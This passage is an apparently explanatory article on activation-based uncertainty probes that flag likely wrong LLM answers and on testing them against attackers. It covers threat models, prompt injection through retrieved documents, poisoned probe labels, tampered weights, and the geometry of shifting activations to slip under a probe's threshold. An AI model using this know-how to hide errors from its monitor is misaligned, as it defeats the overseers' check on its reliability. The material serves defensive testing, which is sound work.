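# Testing activation-based uncertainty monitors against deliberate manipulation

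## How a monitor reads uncertainty from a model's activations

Large language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so their wrong answers tend to look just like their right ones. An activation-based uncertainty monitor is a small program that runs beside a model and tries to tell the two apart. It combines numbers that the model computes while processing a question into one score, and flags the answer when the score indicates a likely error. Much of the work on these monitors is academic, but *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Capital One, an American bank, runs in production for its customer-support agents. An attacker who can make a wrong answer score as reliable can get it past the monitor, so operators need to know how a monitor performs under deliberate manipulation as well as on ordinary questions.

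An uncertainty monitor is meant to detect an unreliable state, in which the model is about to give, or has just given, an answer it cannot support. Nobody can observe this state directly, so tests check whether the answer is wrong instead. This measure is imperfect because a lucky guess counts as reliable.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the model's activations, also called hidden states. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, so a twenty-token answer produces about 2.6 million numbers.

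A monitor normally uses a tiny part of the model's activations, and its designer has to choose which part, including which token position to read. A reading at the last token of the question gives a score before the model writes anything, so the operator can refuse without generating an answer. A reading at the end of the answer can reflect what the model wrote. Other designs average over all the answer's tokens, or score each token as it appears. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) compared readings before and after the answer and found the earlier one only slightly worse.

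The designer must also choose which layer to read. Early layers mostly handle low-level features of the text and the last ones work on picking the next token, so designers usually choose a layer somewhere past the middle. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) searched for the best layer in each size of model they used from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. For readings taken after the answer, the median best layer across three datasets was layer 25 of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 57 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter one. There is no fixed rule for choosing the layer, so designers test the layers on held-out data and keep the one that performs best.

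### From activation to score to action

The probe is the part that turns activations into a score. In its simplest form, a linear probe, it computes

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds everything up. With only three activations, h = (0.4, −1.2, 2.0), weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.9, the score is 0.4 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.5. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and 0.5 becomes 0.62. For a model with 4,096 activations per token the whole probe is 4,097 numbers. Geometrically, w is one direction in a space of thousands, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. Two activations that differ only at right angles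 to w get exactly the same score.

To find w and b, a developer asks the model a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers, saves the activation for each, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The model itself stays unchanged. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu et al., 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input under matched conditions and found that plain hidden states with a linear probe were hard to beat on data like the training data. Larger probe networks added little once the input was good, and about 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful performance. Labels from a second language model acting as judge produced better probes than labels based on word overlap with a reference answer.

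An operator turns a probe into an uncertainty monitor by adding a threshold for its risk score and an action to take when the score exceeds it, such as withholding the answer or sending it to a person.

### Measuring how well the score separates right from wrong

Suppose a model gives five answers. The monitor assigns risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to the two wrong ones, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three right ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags one of the two wrong answers, so its true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is 0.5. It also flags one of the three right answers, so its false positive rate is 0.33. The wrong answer at 0.4 is a hidden error, meaning a wrong answer that the monitor scores as reliable.

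Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it without flagging any more right answers in this example, but a lower threshold usually flags more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. The five answers make six such pairs, and the wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over thresholds nobody would use in practice, careful papers also report the true positive rate at one fixed false positive rate, often 10%.

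The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, is closer to what an operator does with the score. Reject answers one by one, riskiest first, and after each step note the average quality of those that remain. The area under that curve, rescaled, is the ratio, which Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, write as

PRR = (AUC of the monitor − AUC of random rejection) / (AUC of a perfect ranking − AUC of random rejection)

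As answers are rejected one at a time from the set of five, the share of correct answers among those remaining goes from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. A perfect ranking would give 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and random rejection would stay at 0.60 on average. If we use the mean height of each curve in place of its area, the ratio is (0.803 − 0.600)/(0.870 − 0.600), or about 0.75. A ratio of 0 is no better than chance, and a negative ratio is worse than chance. Unlike AUROC, the ratio also works when answers can be partly right, such as a summary that is mostly accurate.

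None of these numbers measures calibration, which is whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of error. The usual metric, expected calibration error, sorts the scores into bins (Srey and colleagues use ten) and averages the gap between predicted and actual error rates, so 0 is best.

### What developers train probes to predict

The most direct thing for a monitor to predict is whether a statement is correct. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), a probe that later work still uses as a baseline. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. For example, a true sentence might give hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and a false one might give it as 34. They fed each sentence to a model, recorded the activations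 at one layer, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to output the probability that the sentence was true, always testing on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. Asking one of the models directly whether the sentences were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave at most 56% accuracy.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reran the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, an average of 0.828 against the original 0.830 at the middle layer of Llama 2 7B. But they objected to the data, because many of the false sentences are absurd (one has a zebra flying from place to place) and a language model would be unlikely to write them. The method was harder to apply to text that the models had generated themselves, and the best layer changed too. The middle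 layers did best on the template sentences, but on 245 statements written by OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.77 and the middle one only 0.68. A monitor has to judge answers the model really gives, so newer correctness probes are trained on such answers.

Labels for correctness cost money, because somebody or something has to know the right answer. Semantic entropy avoids this. The idea is to ask the same question several times with some randomness switched on and see whether the answers agree in meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer, so a separate language-inference model checks each pair and groups two answers together if each implies the other. If N samples fall into clusters of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, then each cluster's share is p_k = n_k/N, and in the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the semantic entropy is

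H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

If ten answers fall into meaning clusters of 5, 3 and 2, the clusters' shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For each share p, the term −p ln p is 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322 respectively, and the terms sum to an entropy of about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten identical answers form one cluster with share 1, so the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which occurs when all ten answers differ in meaning.

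Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. For each training question, they saved the activation, sampled ten answers, and computed the entropy. They then split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible, and trained the probe to predict the group. In 2024, on models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, these probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. A more persuasive result than these averages came from giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer along with each trivia question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut the measured entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, though it had never been trained on questions with passages.

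However, entropy does not detect errors that a model makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0, the same as a model that is right ten times. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such errors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose right and wrong answers clustered together at zero entropy. On the same questions, a correctness probe still gave these answers different risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. A probe that predicts entropy perfectly would therefore miss these errors even without an attacker.

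Both targets give one score per answer, which can't show which details are invented when a long answer mixes true and false ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to score every token, focusing on entities such as names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model with web search, marked each entity in long answers as supported or not. At token i the probe computes σ(w·hᵢ + b), and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. The maximum matters because an error may affect only part of an entity, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002", and the training method rewards the probe for a high score on at least one token of a false entity.

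These automatic labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with them on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the untouched entities. Some of the mistakes later attributed to the probe must therefore be labelling errors. Entity labels are also poorly suited to false relations between two real things, since neither thing is invented.

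The last kind of target needs no wrong answers at all. It treats an unfamiliar activation as a risky one and measures how far it lies from the training data. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *LM-Polygraph* (2023) gives as

MD = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average training activation and C is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together. Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for more in a direction where the training activations hardly vary. A relative version subtracts the distance to a large body of general text, so that merely unusual wording costs less. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) refines this by computing the distance token by token, against activations from high-quality answers only, and averaging over the answer. The weak point is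 easy to see: an answer can be wrong on a perfectly familiar topic. Stacey and colleagues tested probes built on these token distances with Llama-3.1-8B and short answers. They reached a PRR of 0.30, or 0.47 in the relative version, while a SAPLMA probe on a middle layer reached 0.63.

### Why operators want probes, and how well current ones do

Semantic entropy needs five to ten generations for every question, so it takes five to ten times as much compute as simply answering. A probe can use the activations from the one pass the model makes anyway. For a service that handles thousands of questions a day while people wait, this difference is usually enough reason to choose a probe. A probe can also trigger a warning in the middle of an answer, which is hard to do with sampling.

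*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by whether they need only the text, the token probabilities, or the model's internals. Probes need the internals, so a company can use them on a model it runs itself but not on a closed model it rents through an interface. Across 16 detectors and 17 datasets, Li and colleagues found that more access raised the best achievable result but did not guarantee a robust gain.

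A fair test of a probe therefore compares it with the token-probability baseline, an uncertainty score that uses only the probabilities the model gives its own output tokens and takes almost no extra compute. The table compares recent probes with that baseline or with semantic entropy. All figures are AUROC on data similar to the training data, and they are often much lower on other data.

| Work | Model and questions | Probe | Without a probe |
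|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, trivia | 0.89 | 0.84 (semantic entropy) |
| Phillips and colleagues | Ministral 8B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.82 (semantic entropy) |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 0.92 | 0.94 (token probabilities) |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, trivia | 0.95 | 0.84 (token probabilities) |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, long answers | 0.87 | 0.71 (semantic entropy) |
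| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, bank support | 0.77 | 0.66 (token probabilities) |

Probes lead in most rows, but on short answers the lead can disappear. The PRR figures from Stacey and colleagues show the same pattern. On short answers, the SAPLMA probe scored higher than the token-probability baseline with Llama-3.1-8B (0.63 to 0.57) but lower with Gemma-2-9B (0.58 to 0.64). On long answers, the probe scored 0.32 with both models, while the baseline was no better than chance. The case for using a probe is therefore much stronger for long answers, although its performance on them is mediocre.

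More elaborate probes do better. Obeso and colleagues trained small add-on weights inside the model, known as LoRA adapters, along with the probe, which raised the long-answer figure for Llama-3.3-70B from 0.87 to 0.90, but adapters can change what the model writes. Mrykhin and Malykh leave the model unchanged and insert a few trained vectors into its input, which raised the AUROC for Qwen3-32B on trivia from 0.76 to 0.87. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and raised the AUROC on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.90 to 0.95. At a 10% false positive rate, however, the share of false entities caught rose only from 69% to 70%, so an operator who can tolerate only a fixed rate of false alarms would hardly notice the improvement. Their results call for some caution because the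 table prints the same figures under AUROC and accuracy, probably a copying slip.

Comparing figures between papers is risky. A linear probe on trivia questions scores 0.76 in Mrykhin and Malykh and 0.95 in Obeso and colleagues. The models, the training data and the way of scoring an answer all differ, and we can't tell from the two numbers which of these caused the gap.

### From a score to a withheld answer

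In Capital One's system, for example, a support agent asks a question, a search component fetches passages from the bank's internal documents, and Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer from them. The system then runs the question, passages and answer through the model again, takes the activations for the answer's tokens at one layer, and feeds them in order to an LSTM, a small network that processes sequences. The LSTM outputs a confidence score, with higher scores indicating a more reliable answer, and the agent sees the answer only if the score exceeds a threshold. For training data, the team sampled cases from the agents' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and had subject experts review them.

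With no filter, 90% of the answers were right. With the threshold at 0.5, 95% of the displayed answers were right and the system withheld 29.9% of all answers. These rounded figures imply that, per thousand answers, the system stopped roughly 60 wrong ones, still showed 40 wrong ones, and withheld 240 right ones, for a true positive rate of about 0.6 and a false positive rate of about 0.27. The system thus withheld about four right answers for each wrong one it stopped, but Huang and colleagues argue that in a bank a wrong answer is far worse than a missing one. The second run through the model also reduces the speed advantage. Stopping at layer 16 of 32 cut the average delay from 206 to 127 milliseconds, with slightly higher precision and a similar share of answers withheld.

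The trade-off between preventing false answers and keeping correct ones gets worse when the model is wrong more often. Obeso and colleagues tested their probe on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of them and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. When they let the probe halt the model in the middle of an answer, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones, and they judged the method not ready for production.

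Instead of withholding an answer, a system can ask the user for missing details. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a linear probe on pairs of clear and deliberately vague medical questions. Their system reads the probe before the model answers and asks for clarification when the score passes a threshold. Across four open models, this raised answer accuracy by an average of 9.48% over the comparison methods. However, the probe detects unclear questions, which are only one reason an answer may be wrong.

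The threshold depends on how many errors the operator will tolerate. In the standard procedure, as Phillips and colleagues describe it, the operator sets a target error rate, takes a set of questions with known answers, and chooses the highest threshold on the risk score that keeps the error rate among answered questions (the risk) within the target. The share of questions answered is called the coverage. The procedure can fail even on ordinary questions. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds set for strict targets on entropy scores alone left the actual error rate well above the target, because too many wrong answers had very low scores. Scores that included a correctness probe brought the error rate much closer to the target.

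## Defining the attacker and what counts as success

Those low-scoring errors appeared without anyone trying to produce them. An attacker tries to produce more, and the odds of success depend on who the attacker is and what they can reach. Testers therefore start by writing a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For a bank's support assistant it might read like this:

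The attacker is an outside company that can edit one document in the assistant's search index. It wants support agents to see a wrong answer about its fees. It knows which open model the bank runs and that a probe monitors the model's activations, but has not seen the probe's weights or the threshold. It cannot change the model, the probe or the bank's software. The attack succeeds on a question if the answer is wrong and its risk score is below the threshold, which the bank fixed before the test.

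Changing any of these sentences changes the test. For instance, an attacker who can edit the bank's software doesn't need to fool the probe.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, is the usual source of vocabulary for describing attacks. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has separate lists for generative systems, which produce text or images, and predictive systems, which assign labels. Both lists apply to a monitored language model, because the model generates text and the probe assigns labels to it. Each attack class has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, in which a document that the model reads contains the attacker's instructions. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on the first page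 of the identifier index, so it is safer to copy identifiers from the body of the report.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want a wrong answer to look reliable so that it reaches the user. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls this an overconfidence attack. In one example, a tool counts people in a crowd from video. If an attacker lowers the tool's stated uncertainty, police officers will trust an undercount that it made in bad weather. In NIST's terms, an overconfidence attack is an integrity violation, in which the system keeps running but produces what the attacker wants.

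An underconfidence attack makes right answers look unreliable. NIST classes this as an availability breakdown, because users lose access to a service that would have worked. In the Capital One figures, about 660 of every thousand answers were right and reached the support agent. If an attacker pushed half of those to the wrong side of the threshold, the system would withhold about 630 answers per thousand instead of 300, and agents would not put up with that for long. If the bank then switched the monitor off, all 100 wrong answers per thousand would reach the agents, up from 40, even though the attacker had not made any wrong answer look reliable.

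Ledda and colleagues defined both attacks but tested only overconfidence attacks, and only on image models. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) lists attacks with narrower aims. Some made unfamiliar inputs look familiar, which would matter for monitors that measure distance from the training data, and others worsened a model's calibration. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how even a model's own provider could lower its confidence on chosen inputs while keeping the labels correct.

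NIST also lists extracting private information and getting a model to do something its owner forbids as attacker goals. Neither produces a hidden error by itself. But someone who steals the probe's weights learns the direction w, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that model theft is often a step towards another attack.

### What the attacker knows

In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can only use the system as a customer would. Gray-box attackers fall between the two, and most realistic attackers of a monitor are in this group.

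It helps to specify separately whether the attacker has access to the model's weights, the probe's weights, the threshold, and the result of each attempt. A company that runs Llama 3.1 8B may keep its probe secret, but anyone can download the same model and compute the activations that the probe will read. Keeping the probe secret also gives limited protection, because a few hundred labelled examples are enough to train a useful probe. An outsider could therefore train a substitute, which may weight the activations in a similar way. A tester can measure how similar the two probes are.

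An attacker can also learn from the monitor's behaviour. If the system withholds every answer that scores above a set threshold, an attacker who uses it can tell from each reply which side of the threshold the score fell on. A system that displays the score reveals much more. Vassilev and colleagues list limits on the detail of outputs and on the number of queries among the ways to make attacks harder, though such limits also make the system somewhat less useful to legitimate users.

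White-box tests are meant to find the worst case, so they assume an attacker who may never exist. NIST's definition of white-box includes adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. A monitor that withstands a competent white-box attack should also withstand attackers who have the same access but know less. A failure is harder to interpret, because the attack may have depended on knowledge that real attackers would lack.

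### What the attacker can touch

The threat model lists capabilities separately from knowledge because an attacker who can read the probe's weights may not be able to change them. An attacker could interfere with a monitored model in five places, and the table gives the nearest NIST capability for each.

| Place | NIST capability | Who could reach it | Evidence of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Query access | Any user, or a program between the user and the model | The prompt, if the operator logs it |
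| Retrieved documents and tool outputs | Resource control | Anyone who can edit a page, file or database that the system reads | The text the model received, if logged, and the document's edit history |
| Model weights | Model control | The model's supplier, a fine-tuning contractor, an insider | A file fingerprint that differs from the one on record |
| Probe's training data | Training data control | Annotators, users whose feedback becomes labels, whoever runs the judge model | The examples and labels, if the team keeps them with their origin |
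| Software between model and probe | Source code control | Engineers who can deploy code, suppliers of software libraries, cloud administrators | Access logs, and a score that differs when recomputed |

The person who sends a prompt isn't always the attacker. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied a man-in-the-middle attack, in which a compromised program, such as a browser extension, adds text to an honest user's question on its way to the model. The operator's log would then show the altered question under the user's name, so finding the change would require a copy of the original question from the user's side.

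Retrieved text matters most in systems like Capital One's, which write their answers from documents. Language models receive documents and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who controls a document may be able to influence the answer without having an account, and the victim is often an ordinary user. Because web pages change, a log of links is weak evidence of what the model received, so the operator should store the text itself.

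The standard check for model weights is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash only detects changes made after someone recorded it, so it would still match if a supplier delivered a model with a hidden trigger already inside. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which such triggers survived later fine-tuning and safety training.

A probe's training set is small, which makes it easier both to corrupt and to check. Ten false labels in a set of 200 are 5% of the data, but a team can review 200 answers by hand, which nobody can do for the text that trained the language model. The threat model should also state whether the attacker controls labels or can only add examples, which NIST calls the label limit. A support agent who clicks thumbs-down on good answers has some influence over labels, at least until an expert reviews them.

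Anyone who controls the software between the model and the probe can alter the activation, the score or the threshold directly. The prompt, answer and weights would still look normal. An operator can find this tampering by running the logged question and answer through a clean copy of the system and comparing the scores, allowing for small rounding differences. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so testers have to specify in the threat model whether the test covers them.

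### A wrong answer with a low score

An attack that makes a wrong answer look reliable succeeds when two things are true together: the answer is wrong, and its risk score is below the threshold. The tester fixes the threshold beforehand. The resulting rate of hidden errors is a product:

hidden-error rate = (share of answers that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers that score below the threshold)

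An attacker can raise the left factor by causing errors or the right factor by concealing them. The invented figures below show what happens when a test reports only one factor.

| Case | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share of them below the threshold | Hidden errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Attack A | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Attack B | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Attack C | 400 | 40% | 160 |

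Attack A reduces accuracy the most, but no more wrong answers get past the monitor than without an attack. It may still count as a denial of service, since the system withholds most of its answers. Attack B conceals the largest share of errors. Attack C does the most harm, although it ranks first on neither measure. The average risk score is an even worse guide to harm, since it can fall merely because correct answers received lower scores.

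Fastowski and colleagues found that an attack can make a model give more wrong answers without raising its uncertainty. They tested seven models on three sets of factual questions and measured token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens. The most direct attack added an instruction to answer wrongly. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, it made about half of the answers wrong and raised the average entropy on trivia questions from 0.21 to 0.60. Putting a false statement before the question made about 70% of the answers wrong, but entropy on the same trivia questions fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. On a second question set, entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26.

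An operator watching entropy would probably have noticed the instruction and missed the false statement. I say only "probably" because these averages include answers that stayed right and there was no threshold, so nobody can count hidden errors from them. They are also token-probability scores, and a probe might have reacted differently. None of these attacks was designed to keep uncertainty low, though Fastowski and colleagues mention such attackers as a future possibility.

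Few tests measure both whether an attacker can turn a right decision into a wrong one and whether the confidence gate holds. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions with a stated confidence, measures both. According to the paper, researchers usually evaluate confidence-based abstention on benign inputs.

Both it and Fastowski and colleagues attack only questions that the model initially answers correctly. This makes sense for measuring the errors an attack causes, but a test of a monitor should also include questions that the model already gets wrong and the monitor already flags. On these, the attacker only has to lower the monitor's uncertainty score, which may well be easier than causing a new error and concealing it. Errors that the monitor already missed before the attack should not count as successes for the attacker.

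Conversely, an underconfidence attack succeeds when the answer is right, its score is above the threshold, and the score would have been below the threshold without the attack.

Concealment is possible without new errors in at least one setting. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, corrupted image classifiers' confidence without lowering their accuracy. Attackers with full access to a language model have also defeated probes, but mainly probes that detect harmful requests. For probes that detect wrong answers, the closest example is in *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a full-access attack on the activations a hallucination probe reads. That attack moved the activations towards the pattern of hallucinated answers, while concealment would require moving them away from it.

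### How far an activation has to move

The arithmetic of a linear probe explains why concealment is possible in principle. If something adds a shift δ to the activation h, the score s = w·h + b becomes

w·(h + δ) + b = s + w·δ

When w has length 1, a shift of length r changes the score by r cos θ, where θ is the angle between the shift and w. The largest possible drop is r, when the shift points exactly against w. The amount by which the score exceeds the threshold is therefore also the shortest distance the activation must move to get under it. This distance is called the margin. (If w has another length, divide by that length. The score here is the raw one, before the sigmoid.)

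Suppose an activation has length 10, w has length 1, and the score is 1.5 above the threshold, so the monitor flags the answer. Rotating the activation by 10 degrees without changing its length moves its tip by 2 × 10 × sin 5°, or about 1.74. If the tip moves directly against w, the score falls by 1.74, to 0.24 below the threshold. For example, if b and the threshold are both 0, the activation starts about 81 degrees from w, and rotating it 10 degrees farther from w lowers the score from 1.5 to about −0.24.

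A random shift of the same length, 1.74, typically changes the score by only about 0.03, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. This is because, in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between a random direction and any particular w is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A random shift would need a length of about 96, almost ten times that of the activation itself, to have a fair chance of crossing the threshold.

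*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that the gap between random and aligned shifts grows with √d for any score of the form w·x + b, where d is the number of dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to gently curved boundaries, so replacing a linear probe with a small neural network would not necessarily remove the gap. They also found that an attacker who can choose the best shift within m randomly selected dimensions needs a shift about √(d/m) times as long as the margin. With 1% of the dimensions, the required length is about ten times the margin, or 15 in the example.

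Testing with noise is therefore a poor substitute for testing against an attacker, because a monitor whose scores barely change under ordinary typos may still be vulnerable to a small shift in the right direction.

These numbers depend on how the monitor combines token scores. If it averages the scores of 20 tokens, an attacker who changes only one token would have to shift it by 30 to lower the average by 1.5. If the monitor takes the highest score, the attacker has to bring down every token above the threshold.

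### What an attacker can do with text alone

None of this shows that an attacker who can only type could produce the aligned shift. The attacker chooses the words, but the model computes the activations from them, so the attacker can't add a δ to the activations directly.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, calculated how much control an attacker loses when limited to changing input tokens instead of activations. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives the attacker about 16 bits of control. Setting one token's activation in a small model, with 512 numbers of 16 bits each, gives 8,192 bits. In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, but could do the same by controlling about 1/24 of one token's activation. Fort tested attacks on the model's output and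 did not use an uncertainty probe, so the ratio may be different for a risk score.

Fort also noted that models that accept images often insert them as activations between the text tokens, and that some retrieval systems do the same with encoded passages. The threat model for such a system should therefore include outsiders who can influence activations through inputs other than text.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, an attacker limited to words almost surely cannot reproduce a steered activation exactly. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the activations they can produce are isolated points, and a steered activation almost surely lands in a gap between them. Even if someone picks the vector to force a match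 at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next. In experiments on three small models, a search algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token for steered ones.

Success with steering is therefore no evidence that a prompt could do the same. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a monitor is safe from prompts either, because it only rules out exact matches, and an attacker doesn't need one. With a linear probe, any activation on the low side of the threshold will do, and that side is half of the whole space. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

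Ordinary text routinely moves activations along w, which is how the probe distinguishes one answer from another. When Kossen and colleagues added passages to trivia questions, the probe's scores fell, but the answers also became more accurate. The attacker needs text that lowers the score while the answer stays wrong. Such text is geometrically possible, but it may not exist for a given monitor, so a tester has to look for it with real prompts and documents.

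## Measuring the monitor before any attack

An attacker's text usually differs from ordinary text in ways unrelated to the attack. It may deal with a new subject or contain odd spelling, and the server may process it alongside different requests. Any of these differences can change a risk score, so a tester who only compares scores before and after an attack may attribute the whole change to the attack.

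Before the attack phase starts, the tester should measure how many hidden errors the monitor misses when the documents are honest but cover the same subject as the attack. Suppose the bank's monitor misses 40 hidden errors per thousand answers, and the number rises to 95 after a tester plants false documents about foreign mortgages. If honest documents about foreign mortgages raise the number to 90, perhaps because the probe's training data contained nothing on the subject, then the false ones added only 5 of the 55 extra misses. In that case, the bank needs better training data more than it needs a defence against the attack.

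Researchers have measured how new data, typing errors and server settings affect probes. Only the main study of new data used uncertainty probes, so the other results can guide what to measure on the monitor but can't replace those measurements.

### New data

A distribution shift is a difference between a probe's training data and the data it is used on. Stacey and colleagues built a test suite called ProbeDrift to measure how much such shifts harm uncertainty probes. They trained over 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, and varied the training data while keeping the test questions fixed.

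For a test on trivia questions, the closest training set was other questions from the same trivia collection. The next closest mixed 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both questions and summaries. The remaining sets were a collection of medical questions, a mixture of three summarisation datasets, and a dataset of chat summaries. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance) for a SAPLMA probe on the middle layer, averaged over three test datasets.

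| Probe's training data | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| None (token-probability baseline) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

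On short answers from Llama, the probe's score falls from slightly above the token-probability baseline to far below it, at 0.32 against 0.57. The baseline's score is the same in every row because it uses no training data. Stacey and colleagues also tested ten other methods that use a trained probe, and only one beat the baseline on short answers under any shift. That method, which combines a distance-based probe with token probabilities, scored 0.59 with Llama after training on the nine other datasets.

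The small differences in the table mean little. Stacey and colleagues repeated one of the different-task tests with five random seeds and got an average of 0.22, whereas the first seed had given 0.30. The levels also mix several changes, since a new dataset brings new topics, answer lengths and difficulty. This may be why a probe trained on medical questions did worse on other questions than a probe trained on summaries did.

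On long answers, the probe was close to chance after every shift, but this result depends heavily on how the answers are graded. The figures in the table come from AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference text. When Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade one set of long biomedical answers for both training and testing, the probe scored 0.69 on familiar data and 0.31 and 0.46 under two kinds of shift. With AlignScore as the grader in testing, the same probe scored −0.08 on familiar data. The two graders evidently measure different qualities in long answers. A tester therefore has to use the same grader for the baseline and the attack, or a change of grader could look like a change in the monitor.

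Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked reasonably well when trained and tested on the same dataset, even for datasets where transferred probes failed. The failures therefore do not mean that the activations have lost the information. Each dataset seems to have a useful direction w, but the direction learned from one dataset can work poorly on another.

Some design choices that hardly matter on familiar data make a large difference after a shift. Averaged over both models and three datasets, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and one on the last layer scored 0.52. When the training data came from a different task, those scores fell to 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the activations over all the answer's tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data, and reading only the last token scored 0.57, but after a change of task the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. A developer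 who compares designs only on held-out questions from the training collection would miss both differences. Larger probe networks and more training data did not help much. With Llama, four times as many training examples raised the different-task score from 0.30 to 0.32, well within the variation between seeds.

#### Backing off to token probabilities

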